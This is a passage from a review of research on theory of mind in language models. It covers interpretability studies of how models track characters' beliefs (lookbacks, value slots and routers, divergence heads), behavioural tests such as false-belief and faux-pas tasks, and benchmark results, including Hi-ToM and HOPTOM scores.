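| Llama-3-8B | 61.7%, 49.0% | 6.14, 7.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9%, 43.4% | 6.85, 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.3%, 38.1% | 7.46, 8.20 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8%, 63.4% | 7.77, 7.67 |

The theory-of-mind score averages accuracy across eight kinds of story, including controls in which nobody has a false belief. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, false-belief accuracy on stories about mislabelled containers rose from 87.5% to 96% after the damage, while accuracy on the version with an open container fell from 41% to 17%. The drop in this model's average therefore can't mean that it lost the ability to attribute false beliefs.

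The damage also harmed abilities that are not specific to reasoning about minds. The affected models became worse at copying text, and most scored lower on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Wu and colleagues traced this to rotary position embedding, which encodes each word's position by rotating parts of the activations. The sensitive parameters act on the parts that carry most of this positional signal. Jamba does not use rotary position embedding, and no pattern of damage significantly lowered its score.

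A news release from the Stevens Institute of Technology presents the study as evidence that models use position-tracking patterns to form internal "beliefs". A simpler reading is that a model needs word order to follow any story, including one about beliefs. To test whether the study's selected parameters are specific to mental states, researchers could use the same method to select parameters for a task that doesn't involve minds, then check whether damaging those lowers theory-of-mind scores just as much.

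### False beliefs and false photographs

Brain researchers faced the same problem and compared stories about false beliefs with stories about pictures that contain false information. If someone photographs a marble in a basket and then moves the marble to a box, the photograph is as outdated as Sally's belief but doesn't involve a mind.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used this kind of contrast to look for units in language models that respond more to mental states. They had GPT-5 write 100 new stories for each condition and tested every unit for a consistent difference. Earlier work with a very small set of stories had found no strong evidence of such units, but with the larger set they found causal evidence. Across 48 models, accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks correlated at 0.68 with accuracy on pragmatics, the understanding of what speakers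 imply. The researchers describe their evidence that the two abilities share mechanisms as suggestive.

By contrast, the domain-general mechanism that Sahin and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also handles stories about false photographs, and even tasks that use no natural language. The two results are compatible, because Tsvilodub and colleagues' method subtracts the response to photographs and so can't detect anything that both kinds of story need. Sahin and colleagues' result suggests that the model relies heavily on what this subtraction removes.

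### Steering studies from 2026

Li, Shi and Deng (2026) conclude in *CoSToM* that early layers encode most theory-of-mind information, which differs from the probing studies' conclusions. They ran a negotiation through one copy of a model, took its activations at a chosen layer, and gave them to a second copy, which answered questions about what each negotiator believed, wanted and intended. With Llama-3-8B, the second copy was right about the first negotiator's belief 24% of the time using activations from the earliest layer and 25% using layer 2, but 12% using layer 10 and 9% using layer 24.

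That conclusion doesn't follow, because the second copy can use all its own layers to reason. Activations from the earliest layer are still close to the original text, so the second copy may have inferred the answer from the negotiation. Later activations are less like the input the second copy normally receives, which could explain the decline. A linear probe cannot do this kind of reasoning, so it gives better evidence about what a layer has already computed.

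CoSToM then "steers" the first copy by training small additions to its early layers, called adapters, until the second copy gives the right answers about mental states. Li and colleagues report better dialogue in negotiation and persuasion. However, training on labelled beliefs and desires creates a representation more than it reveals an emergent one. The comparison systems used either prompting or the same theory-of-mind training data. None learned equally detailed non-mental facts about the dialogue, so we can't tell whether the gains depend specifically on mental states.

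In another steering study, published in the workshop volume edited by Alon and colleagues, Ivan Chulo and Ananya Joshi argue that emotional processing mediates theory of mind in Gemma-3-4B. If emotion-related activity rises while answers improve, it may be part of the cause or just a side effect. The decisive test would be to steer the model while holding those activations at their usual level. If the improvement disappeared, emotional processing would be part of how the model reaches its answer. Even then, the claim would need testing on stories like Sally's, which include nothing about anyone's feelings.

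### How the ability grows

Probes need access to activations, but researchers can study the growth of the ability from models' predictions alone. Trott and colleagues gave 41 openly available models passages ending in phrases such as "John looks for the book in the". They compared the probabilities of the two possible locations:

log odds = log P(original location) − log P(new location)

The score should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it. In 14 of the 41 models, the score depended reliably on what John knew. The best models, all versions of OLMo 2 13B, got 74.5% of passages right, compared with 82.7% for people. The average model got 56.4%. These models are far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so their scores do not show the limit of what training on text can produce.

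Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning made a significant difference once the researchers accounted for model size.

Trott and colleagues also asked whether patterns in language could explain human answers. If they could, adding John's knowledge to a model's log odds for a passage should not improve predictions of people's answers. It did for all 41 models, and the best model accounted for only 26% of the variation in human answers between passages. Exposure to language may therefore produce some sensitivity to what others know, but these models do not show that it is enough to reach the human level.

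Language patterns explained a human bias more fully. Both people and models attributed false beliefs more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", and the human effect fell within the range found in models. "Thinks" often introduces something untrue, so a model can get some false-belief questions right by responding to the verb.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tracked this effect through training using saved versions of OLMo 2 and Pythia models. Neither model size nor the amount of training text was enough alone. Every Pythia model stayed at chance, having seen about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance, even though it had seen more text than the Pythia models. The 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models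 improved, but only late in the main phase of training.

At the end of that phase, these two models beat chance on false beliefs only when the passage used a verb such as "thinks". With "looks for", they did worse than chance. Later training on instructions and preferences helped the 13B model most with "looks for" and barely changed its scores with "thinks". This may be why Trott and colleagues found no overall effect of instruction tuning, since they averaged over both wordings.

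Models generally learned to report plain facts, such as where the object was at the end, earlier and with higher accuracy. We would expect this order if a model needs to follow events before it can work out who missed them. But Rivière and colleagues also asked about the character who had moved the object and therefore always knew where it was. OLMo 2 13B's answers about this character still changed with what the *other* character had seen. In the Sally story, this would mean that Sally's absence affected where the model expected Anne to look.

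### How far the word "emergent" applies

There is fairly good evidence that these signals arise without training for that purpose. Llama-2-13B reached about 80% on characters' beliefs before any instruction tuning, so learning to predict text seems to have been enough to produce the signal. The evidence is less clear for models tuned on examples written by people, because those examples may include questions about beliefs.

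The evidence that language models track what a particular character thinks is weaker. The best probes detect more than the truth or a single word cue, but random tokens can disrupt their results, and the confusion between Sally and Anne shows that a model can respond to a character's ignorance but attribute it to the wrong character. "Emergent belief-related information" is a safer description of these results than "an emergent model of other minds".

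Finding this information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Successful steering shows that a direction can change the answer, but the change may push activations into a range they never reach normally. Studies that trace information through the network, such as *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2026), examine more directly how the model normally reaches its answer. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) finds that the model separates a belief from reality through routing at the point of the question, not through the stored value. A probe at the end of a statement might then read the result of that routing, with no lasting record of Noor's belief anywhere earlier.

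A model may also use a belief or desire to answer one request and ignore it in the next. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model correctly says that its negotiating partner wants firewood. When prompted only to continue negotiating, it offers water.

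## How a language model computes what a character believes

Three research groups have gone beyond probes by intervening on activations to trace how a language model works out what a character believes. They wrote different stories and gave different names to the parts they found, but all three tested a version of Qwen2.5-14B, so their accounts should be consistent if all are right.

### Pointers, addresses and payloads

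Prakash et al. wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt states that people form beliefs only about actions they perform or see. The right answer to what Bob believes the bottle contains is therefore "beer". For the cup, the right answer is "unknown", unless the story also states that Bob can observe Carla.

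The main model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered 95% of questions correctly when the stories didn't state who could see whom and 92% when they did. The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Most smaller models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 72% and 31% respectively. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories for which the model answered every question correctly before any intervention.

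A model reads the story before it reaches the question, so it has to store information in a form that it can find later. Prakash et al. call the method they found a lookback. It has three parts:

- The payload is the information that the model will need.
- The address is a label that the model stores next to the payload.
- The pointer is a copy of the same label at the later position where the model needs the payload.

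Attention heads match pointers to addresses. A head computes a list of numbers called a query, q, from the activation at the later position t, and a key, k, from the activation at each earlier position s. The share of its attention that goes to position s is

attention from t to s ∝ exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists. If the pointer matches an address, qₜ · kₛ is large, and the head brings forward the payload stored there.

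The labels in these stories are ordering IDs, which record whether a character, container or drink was the first or second of its kind. To simplify, suppose +1 stands for "first" and −1 for "second", with the character's label before the container's. The address at "beer" is (1, 1) and the one at "coffee" is (−1, −1). A question about Bob and the bottle produces the pointer (1, 1), which scores 2 against "beer" and −2 against "coffee". Without the division by √d, "beer" gets 98% of the attention shared between the two drinks. A question about Bob and the cup produces (1, −1), which scores 0 against both, so neither drink matches and the right answer is "unknown".

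### An answer that neither run gave

In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the question about Bob's bottle leads to these steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at the names and containers hold their ordering IDs. Bob and the bottle are both "first".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activation at "beer" holds the IDs of Bob and the bottle as an address. The payload is the drink's own ID, "first drink".
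3. By layer 34, the IDs of the character and container in the question have reached the last position in the prompt, where they act as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "beer" and retrieves "first drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last position holds "first drink" but not yet the word "beer". The ID now acts as a pointer itself, and between layers 52 and 56 it retrieves the word. This is the answer lookback.

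The best evidence for this account comes from patching the last position. In the original story, the question was about Carla's cup and the answer was "coffee". In a second story, Carla filled her cup first, with tea, and Bob then filled his bottle with another new drink, so the answer to the same question was "tea". The researchers copied the activation at the last position from the second story into a run on the original.

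Copying the activation after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so by then the activation held the word itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer". Neither original run had given that answer, and the second story didn't mention beer. The activation must have carried something like "the first drink", which meant tea in one story and beer in the other.

The researchers also tested whether the address and the pointer come from the same labels. They replaced the activations at the characters and containers with ones from a story that introduced them in the opposite order. The answer usually stayed the same, as expected if the pointer and the address change together. When they also kept the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer could change, the model answered with the other drink.

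### When one character can see the other

Some stories add the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions", so Bob now knows what is in the cup. The proposed explanation is a visibility lookback, in which the model gives the new sentence a label, keeps one copy of the label there as an address, and sends another to later positions as a pointer. To test this, the researchers patched activations from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which they couldn't, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink.

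| Activations replaced | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Visibility sentence only | 10 to 23 |
| Question and answer positions only | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, replacing only the pointer or only the address fails because the two no longer match. Replacing both restores the match, so the lookback probably happens in these layers. Its payload may be the ordering ID of the character being watched. Blocking attention to earlier sentences gave results consistent with this, but the stories had only two characters, which is too few to confirm it.

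These stories also contain no outdated beliefs, because each container is filled only once and a character either knows what is in it or doesn't. Prakash et al. therefore ran some of the tests on BigToM, whose stories do include false beliefs, such as Noor's about the milk. The pointer appeared in similar layers, 33 to 51, but the directions that carried it differed significantly from those in the restaurant stories. The model may use the same procedure in both cases but store the information differently.

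Stories with more characters are harder, and none of the three models consistently solved the three-character version with visibility sentences. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested labels based on order in much longer lists of statements such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". In lists of 20 groups, each linking three items instead of two, order controlled the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. The models also searched by the word in the question or used a pointer tied to the answer word itself. A simulation that combined the three methods matched the models' predictions with 95% agreement. The binding lookback may therefore be only part of how a model would follow a story with 20 characters.

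### A store for the value and a selector for the question

Steele and colleagues gave models stories in which a character's belief conflicts with the truth, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models then completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

Instead of replacing a whole activation, they swapped only the part of it that lies along a few chosen directions, called a subspace:

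new activation = P · (donor activation) + (I − P) · (original activation)

P keeps the part inside the subspace, and I − P keeps the rest. A training procedure called distributed alignment search finds the directions that best change the model's answer to match the donor's, while the model's weights stay fixed.

The researchers trained a subspace to control answers about belief and then applied it, unchanged, to questions about reality. They measured how well it worked as

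transfer = (effect on the other question − effect of random directions) / (effect on its own question − effect of random directions)

A value of 1 means that the subspace works as well on the other question as on its own. Transfer, averaged over both ways of pairing the questions, was 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B. The models therefore use the same directions to store "blue" for Anna's belief and "red" for reality, with nothing to mark which is which. The researchers call these shared directions the value slot.

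The choice between belief and reality happens at the end of the question, in a part of the activation called the router. One experiment isolated the router using the neutral prompt "The cup is", which models usually complete with the true colour. The experiment swapped in a small part of the activation from a text describing a belief about a different object of a different colour, such as a green hat. The model then answered "blue", the colour that Anna believes the cup to be, in 100% of cases. It would have answered "green" if the swapped part had carried a colour. A separate router for reality had the opposite effect. Using either router in place of the other had at most 28% of the normal effect.

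Removing a router from an ordinary run, with no donor text, gives more direct evidence that the model uses it. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router cut accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router cut accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions or the wrong router had almost no effect.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word classified with perfect accuracy whether the colour belonged to a belief or to reality. But the subspace that controlled the answer did not use this information, so the probe alone would have been misleading.

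#### Beliefs that the model has to infer

In some stories, the model has to infer a character's belief because the text doesn't state it. For example, Carol sees Anna paint a cup blue but doesn't see Ben repaint it red, so Carol thinks the cup is still blue.

In the untuned models, a subspace trained on stated beliefs could control inferred ones, and a subspace trained on inferred beliefs could control stated ones, with transfer between 0.74 and 0.97. The two kinds of belief therefore seem to share a value slot. After instruction tuning, however, Qwen2.5-7B's transfer from stated to inferred beliefs was only 0.47, compared with 0.89 in the other direction.

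What the text said about visibility strongly affected the answer only when the model had to infer the belief. In those cases, switching which painter Carol saw changed the answer 99% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 99.5% in Mistral-7B. When the story stated the belief outright, adding a sentence about visibility left the answer unchanged in 100% and 95% of cases, respectively. The experiment changed the text rather than the activations, so it shows that the answer depends on visibility but doesn't show where the model works this out.

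The ability to use visibility appeared between about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Three 7B models solved the task regardless of which painter came last. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right, but its accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on the painters' order, and Pythia-2.8B mostly repeated the last colour. Qwen was the only family tested at both sizes, so differences between families could explain some of the change.

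The scores also depended on the prompt. With four worked examples, a 3B model scored 87% on the visibility task regardless of order, which suggests that it already had some of the ability. The examples didn't help the 3B model separate belief from reality when the two conflicted, but they raised a 7B model's score on that task to 95%.

Evidence about second-order beliefs is still early. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace for what one character thinks transferred at 0.90 to what a second character thinks the first one thinks. In Qwen2.5-14B, the second-order question had its own router. Each result comes from a single model, but together they suggest that second-order beliefs reuse the same store and add a new router.

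### Heads that respond to outdated information

Sahin and colleagues examined each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated some of the tests on Gemma-2-27B-it. In one of their stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching story without beliefs, someone photographs the truck before the owner moves it.

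A third version uses Python. A program creates a list called a, defines b from it, and then changes an item in a. The question is what b now contains. It still has the old item if it is a copy of a, but has the new one if b is only another name for a.

To find heads that detect an outdated belief, the researchers paired stories that had the same answer. In one, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice misses it. In the other, it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. She would look on Elm Avenue in both, so copying a head's output from the first story to the second can't carry over a different answer. If the head signals "this belief is outdated", however, copying it should push the model towards Juniper Lane, where the truck used to be in the second story. The researchers scored each head by

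score = change in [logit(predicted answer) − logit(correct answer)]

A logit is the model's raw score for a word. Increasing the difference between the predicted answer's logit and the alternative's by 2.3 multiplies the odds of the predicted answer by about ten.

The heads that detect divergence (a mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world) were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48. A second test, which kept the belief's status fixed and changed the answer, identified retrieval heads in layers 36 to 46. The scores from the two tests had a correlation of only 0.21 across all heads, so detection and retrieval use largely different heads.

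When both the status and the answer changed, a head's score was close to the sum of its scores in the two separate tests. The correlation with this sum was 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the divergence scores alone and 0.72 for the answer scores alone. In Gemma, the correlation with the sum was 0.99. These results support the idea that two steps combine to produce the answer. Most heads had little effect in any of the tests, so a few dozen strong ones largely determine these correlations.

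The same heads also mattered outside stories about beliefs. Divergence scores for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and at 0.87 with those for Python. The photograph and Python scores correlated at 0.85.

#### Steering one task with a signal from another

Similar scores don't prove that the heads use the same signal in each task. The researchers therefore took the average difference between outdated and up-to-date cases in one task and added it to 22 divergence heads in another. The table shows how far this shifted the model towards the other answer, as a percentage of the effect of the task's own signal. They matched each signal's strength to the task being steered, so the table compares only the signals' directions.

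| Source of the signal | Belief stories | Photograph stories | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python | 75% | 23% | 100% |

The photograph signal steered answers about beliefs slightly better than the belief signal did. But transfer to the other tasks was weaker, especially from Python to photographs, so the tasks share only part of their signal.

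A further experiment tested whether the signal determines where the retrieval heads attend. Subtracting it at four times its usual strength in stories where Alice missed the move made these heads attend more to the truck's current location than to its old one, but accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%. Adding the signal in stories where she saw the move lowered accuracy more, from 93% to 64%.

The researchers then kept the steering in place but restored the retrieval heads' original queries. This reversed 21% of the shift in the model's preference in the first case and 58% in the second. The signal therefore affects the answer partly by redirecting these heads, but much of its effect occurs in other ways.

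In all the stories, the outdated location came first in the text, so a head that detected "the answer is the first location" would have looked the same. The researchers used Python programs to separate the two explanations. Similarities between the heads' outputs matched whether a list was a copy (0.85) much better than they matched any measure of position (0.21 or less). Patching also worked when the answer was at the same position in both programs.

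### How the three accounts fit together

| | Lookbacks | Slot and router | Divergence and retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays in the story | Payload with an address | Value slot | Old and current locations |
| What makes the choice | Pointer from the question | Router at the end of the question | Divergence heads |
| What fetches the answer | Answer lookback | A few late attention heads | Retrieval heads |
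| Whose belief it is | Part of the pointer | Not tested | Not tested |

In all three accounts, the model stores a value and a later signal selects it. The model works out much of the answer when it reaches the question, rather than keeping a finished table of who believes what, like the one in a hand-built belief record.

The retrieval heads and the answer lookback may well be the same part, since both fetch the answer late in the run by matching queries to keys. Sahin and colleagues suggest that their divergence signal determines whether the model uses the old value or the current one, and that a lookback then retrieves that value.

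How the router relates to the lookback is less clear. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, treat them as two stages of one mechanism and say their paper on beliefs showed this. But that paper only suggests that the router may be close to the pointer, and calls for a test on the attention heads' queries first.

The router and the divergence signal are also similar in that both act at the end of the prompt and neither carries the answer. But they should respond differently to a true belief. If Anna correctly believes that a hat is green, a question about her belief should activate the router but not the divergence signal. Researchers could copy the relevant part of the activation from that question into the story about the cup, followed by the neutral prompt "The cup is". If the answer changed to "blue", the copied part would signal "belief". If it stayed "red",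 the copied part would more likely signal whether something is out of date.

Neither signal has been shown to identify whose belief the question is about. Researchers could test this with a story in which Alice thinks the marble is in the basket, Bob thinks it is in the drawer, an old photograph shows it in a bag, and it is really in the box. A signal that meant only "use an outdated value" couldn't distinguish between the basket, the drawer and the bag. Sahin and colleagues name stories with more locations and more than one character as an important next step.

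### A mechanism for minds or for outdated information

Steele and colleagues' paper on mental spaces adds to the evidence from photographs and Python for a general mechanism. They trained one subspace on hypotheticals such as "If things were different, the cup would be green" and others on beliefs, paintings and the past, then applied each to the other kinds of text. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is full control, transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Beliefs were no more distinct from hypotheticals than other kinds of text were.

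Two of those averages only just passed the 0.7 threshold the researchers had set in advance. All three models are also smaller than the models that reliably separated belief from reality in the paper on beliefs. The evidence would be stronger if the result held in models that are good at the task.

Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) argues that much of what current tests measure is the ability to track states as a story changes. Even the part of the lookback that identifies a character may be general, since models use similar labels to store facts such as "Ann loves pie".

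The step from what a character could see to what they know is the most likely to be specific to minds. None of the three studies tested this step with something that records events but has no mind. Researchers could replace Bob with a security camera and write "The camera can record Carla's actions". If patching between that sentence and the one about Bob worked, the visibility lookback would also be general.

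*Mechanist* (2026) adds another candidate, "belief heads" in Pythia and OLMo models. Disabling them worsens the models' answers about beliefs, and they emerge during pretraining at the same time as the ability they support. Showing that they are specific to beliefs, as their name suggests, would require the kind of comparison with photographs and code that Sahin and colleagues made. One of the models, Pythia-2.8B, failed the visibility test by repeating the last colour, so its belief heads may not compute what people have seen.

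#### The comparison with human brains

Sahin and colleagues contrast their result with brain imaging, which many researchers interpret as evidence of specialised machinery for thinking about minds. Much of that evidence comes from the right temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain, above the ear. In 2013, *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample* reported scans of 462 adults without autism. The junction on both sides of the brain was more active during stories about false beliefs than during stories about outdated photographs.

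Stories about false beliefs and stories about photographs may differ in more than whether they involve a mind. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* gives the example of Julia, who sees an ice cream van head for the lake but doesn't see it turn towards the town hall, so she is wrong about where it is now. A photograph of the van correctly shows where it was when the photograph was taken. Some of the extra activity for belief stories could therefore come from handling two conflicting claims about the present.

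Researchers also disagree about what the right temporo-parietal junction does, because it also responds when attention shifts to something unexpected. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, used high-resolution scans and argued that one region handles theory of mind and a neighbouring region handles these shifts of attention. *Unveiling the Role of Theory of Mind* describes the debate as ongoing and cites an analysis of many studies in which the front of the area seemed to serve both functions and the back only theory of mind.

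Subtracting the photograph stories hides any general machinery that both kinds of story need, in the brain studies as in Tsvilodub and colleagues' search for specialised units. The results therefore don't show that people and models solve the task in opposite ways.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

Training a subspace until editing it changes the answer could produce a subspace that the model doesn't normally use. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any neural network to any algorithm if they put no limit on how complicated the match may be. Without such a limit, a good match isn't evidence of how the network works.

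All three studies of beliefs use only simpler interventions, such as swapping whole activations or linear subspaces. This choice relies on a plausible assumption about how models store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model storing such a variable non-linearly.

Comparisons with random directions are essential even for linear subspaces. In one test from the paper on mental spaces, swapping a single random direction changed 58% of answers to the donor's, so the 100% achieved by a trained subspace is weaker evidence than it seems. Predicted results that the training didn't target are stronger evidence, such as the answer "beer", the transfer from photographs to beliefs, and the collapse in accuracy when researchers removed a router from an ordinary run.

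The stories are also short, follow a few templates, and usually have two possible answers. Sahin and colleagues used three templates for stories and one for Python, and Steele and colleagues used a small set of names, objects and colours. The models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters, apart from the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Companies that offer the leading models only through an online interface don't give outsiders access to activations, so these researchers couldn't check whether larger systems work the same way. The experiments also don't explain why models fail when someone alters a familiar story.

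An intervention may also change what a model says without changing what it infers. In the paper on mental spaces, Qwen2.5-3B had to either report an object's colour or apply a rule that sent blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Intervening on a subspace trained on the colour question changed the reported colour every time but never changed who received the object. Intervening on another subspace changed the recipient every time and the reported colour in 32% of cases. If beliefs work in the same way, correcting what a model says a character thinks could leave its plans for dealing with that character unchanged.

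## How reliably language models reason about other minds

Researchers who intervene on activations usually choose stories that the model already answers correctly, so their results provide little evidence of how often it makes mistakes. Since early 2023, other researchers have studied this by changing the stories and counting the errors.

### A claim of emergence and its critics

In February 2023, Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in language models. GPT-3.5 had answered questions about classic false-belief stories about as well as a nine-year-old child. Kosinski argued that either the model has theory of mind or the tests psychologists use on children don't measure it.

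Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded the same month by slightly changing Kosinski's stories. In one of the originals, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label, and the model completes the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". Ullman added details that should have changed the answer, but GPT-3.5 kept giving the original answer.

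| Change to the story | What Sam should believe | GPT-3.5's probability for "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | No reason to expect chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

Ullman also rejected the dilemma, arguing that a test can be valid for people and still mislead us about a machine that reaches its answers differently. If a program gets a hundred small multiplications right and fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers, and an average over all the questions would hide this. The analogy supports treating the failures as informative, but Ullman tested one model on a handful of stories, too few to estimate how often such failures occur.

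Kosinski (2023) later used a stricter set of 40 tasks in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Each task has a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and a reversed version of each of the four. A model solves a task only if it answers all 16 prompts correctly. A model guessing between two answers would solve a task about once in 65,000 tries. A model that answered 90% of prompts correctly would solve only about 19% of the tasks if its errors were independent.

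The journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), reports that GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the false-belief tasks and ChatGPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-old children. This is better evidence than the original study because the tasks include true-belief stories, so a model that always attributes a false belief would fail every task.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did poorly at recognising faux pas, such as a guest criticising a vase without knowing that the host made it. LLaMA2 outperformed people only on the faux pas test.

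Follow-up tests suggested that LLaMA2 had scored well on the faux pas test because it was biased towards saying that the speaker didn't know, which is the right answer in a faux pas story. GPT-4 had scored poorly because it tended not to commit to its inference, even though the inference was right. A score can therefore be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure.

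In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggested that developers may have trained newer models on such tasks. They proposed the transparent container as a test, reasoning that a model that wrongly infers a false belief there has probably been explicitly trained. However, a model could learn the same habit from ordinary text.

### How the word "thinks" changes the answer

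*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) found that explicitly mentioning a character's mental state can lower accuracy. The study tested 17 open-weight models on 192 passages from Trott and colleagues that end either with an action ("goes to get the book from the") or with a stated belief ("thinks the book is in the").

Across the models, the word "thinks" improved accuracy when the character had missed the move and reduced accuracy when the character had seen it. The table shows the results for three sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows how much more often the model chose the original location when the character had missed the move than when they had seen it.

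| Parameters | Wording | Right when character missed the move | Right when character saw it | Effect of what the character saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | "goes to get" | 4% | 100% | 4 points |
| 7 billion | "thinks" | 56% | 69% | 25 points |
| 13 billion | "goes to get" | 54% | 90% | 44 points |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | 94% | 19% | 13 points |
| 32 billion | "goes to get" | 83% | 75% | 58 points |
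| 32 billion | "thinks" | 98% | 35% | 33 points |

When the prompt used "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model was nearly perfect on false-belief stories, but it also chose the original location in 81% of the stories where the character had watched the move. Testing only false beliefs would miss this error. In the two larger models, "thinks" raised the false-belief scores while making their answers depend less on what the character had seen.

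Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked that none of the passages were in OLMo 2's training data. The pattern appeared during pretraining, so a model can over-attribute false beliefs without anyone training it on the test, contrary to what Pang and colleagues assumed. The training data may still have included other stories like Sally and Anne.

Across the 17 models, instruction tuning weakened the pattern, and further training for reasoning strengthened it. The researchers measured the probability of each location directly after the passage, so the reasoning models couldn't write out any steps first. The result may not apply when they can.

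People make some of the same mistakes as language models. Trott and colleagues found that people are also biased towards false beliefs after "thinks". People also find the true-belief versions of these passages slightly harder than the false-belief ones, though the gap is much larger in models. A few errors on altered stories therefore don't show that a respondent lacks theory of mind, and a fair comparison has to give people the same altered stories.

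### Standard tests and the models of 2026

Researchers now rarely rely on a single story. These are some of the most widely used tests:

| Test | Material | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi (2019) | Automatically generated stories about moved objects | Where is the object, and where does each character think it is? |
| BigToM (2023) | 200 structured stories written by a language model | Does a character's belief change after an event they saw or missed? |
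| Hi-ToM (2023) | 120 stories with 600 questions | What does one character think another thinks, up to fourth order? |
| FANToM (2023) | 256 conversations | What does each speaker know, given the parts they heard? |
| ExploreToM (2024) | Generated stories, selected to be difficult | What does each character believe after a series of actions and messages? |
| SimpleToM (2024) | Short everyday stories | Does the model apply the mental states it infers? |

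To expose failures, ExploreToM generates random sequences of actions, such as entering a room, salting an apple or texting someone about it, and tracks what every character believes. It then searches for sequences that models get wrong. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues note in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) that GPT-4o's accuracy was as low as 9% in some configurations. Because the search selects difficult stories, this figure does not measure how often GPT-4o fails on typical ones.

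In their own adaptation, Slater and colleagues did not search for difficult items. GPT-5 answered every question correctly in 77% of the false-belief tasks. This result came from a newer model on easier material, so the rise from 9% to 77% doesn't measure progress.

Errors in the tests' official answers also limit what scores can show. You et al. found that 138 of Hi-ToM's 600 questions have different official answers in two prompt formats. A model that gave the same answer in both formats could score at most 88.5% overall. The problem affects none of the first-order questions but 55 of the 120 fourth-order ones.

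Models can also use shortcuts on Hi-ToM. In 85% of its fourth-order questions, the right answer matches the object's real location or the answer to a question about fewer characters. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored about 80% on the whole test when they reasoned step by step, but those scores are not strong evidence that they can track four layers of belief.

You et al. therefore wrote a harder test, HOPTOM, in which each layer of belief depends on a different event. It contains 100 interactions, each written as both a story and a dialogue. The table shows accuracy when the models answered directly.

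| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
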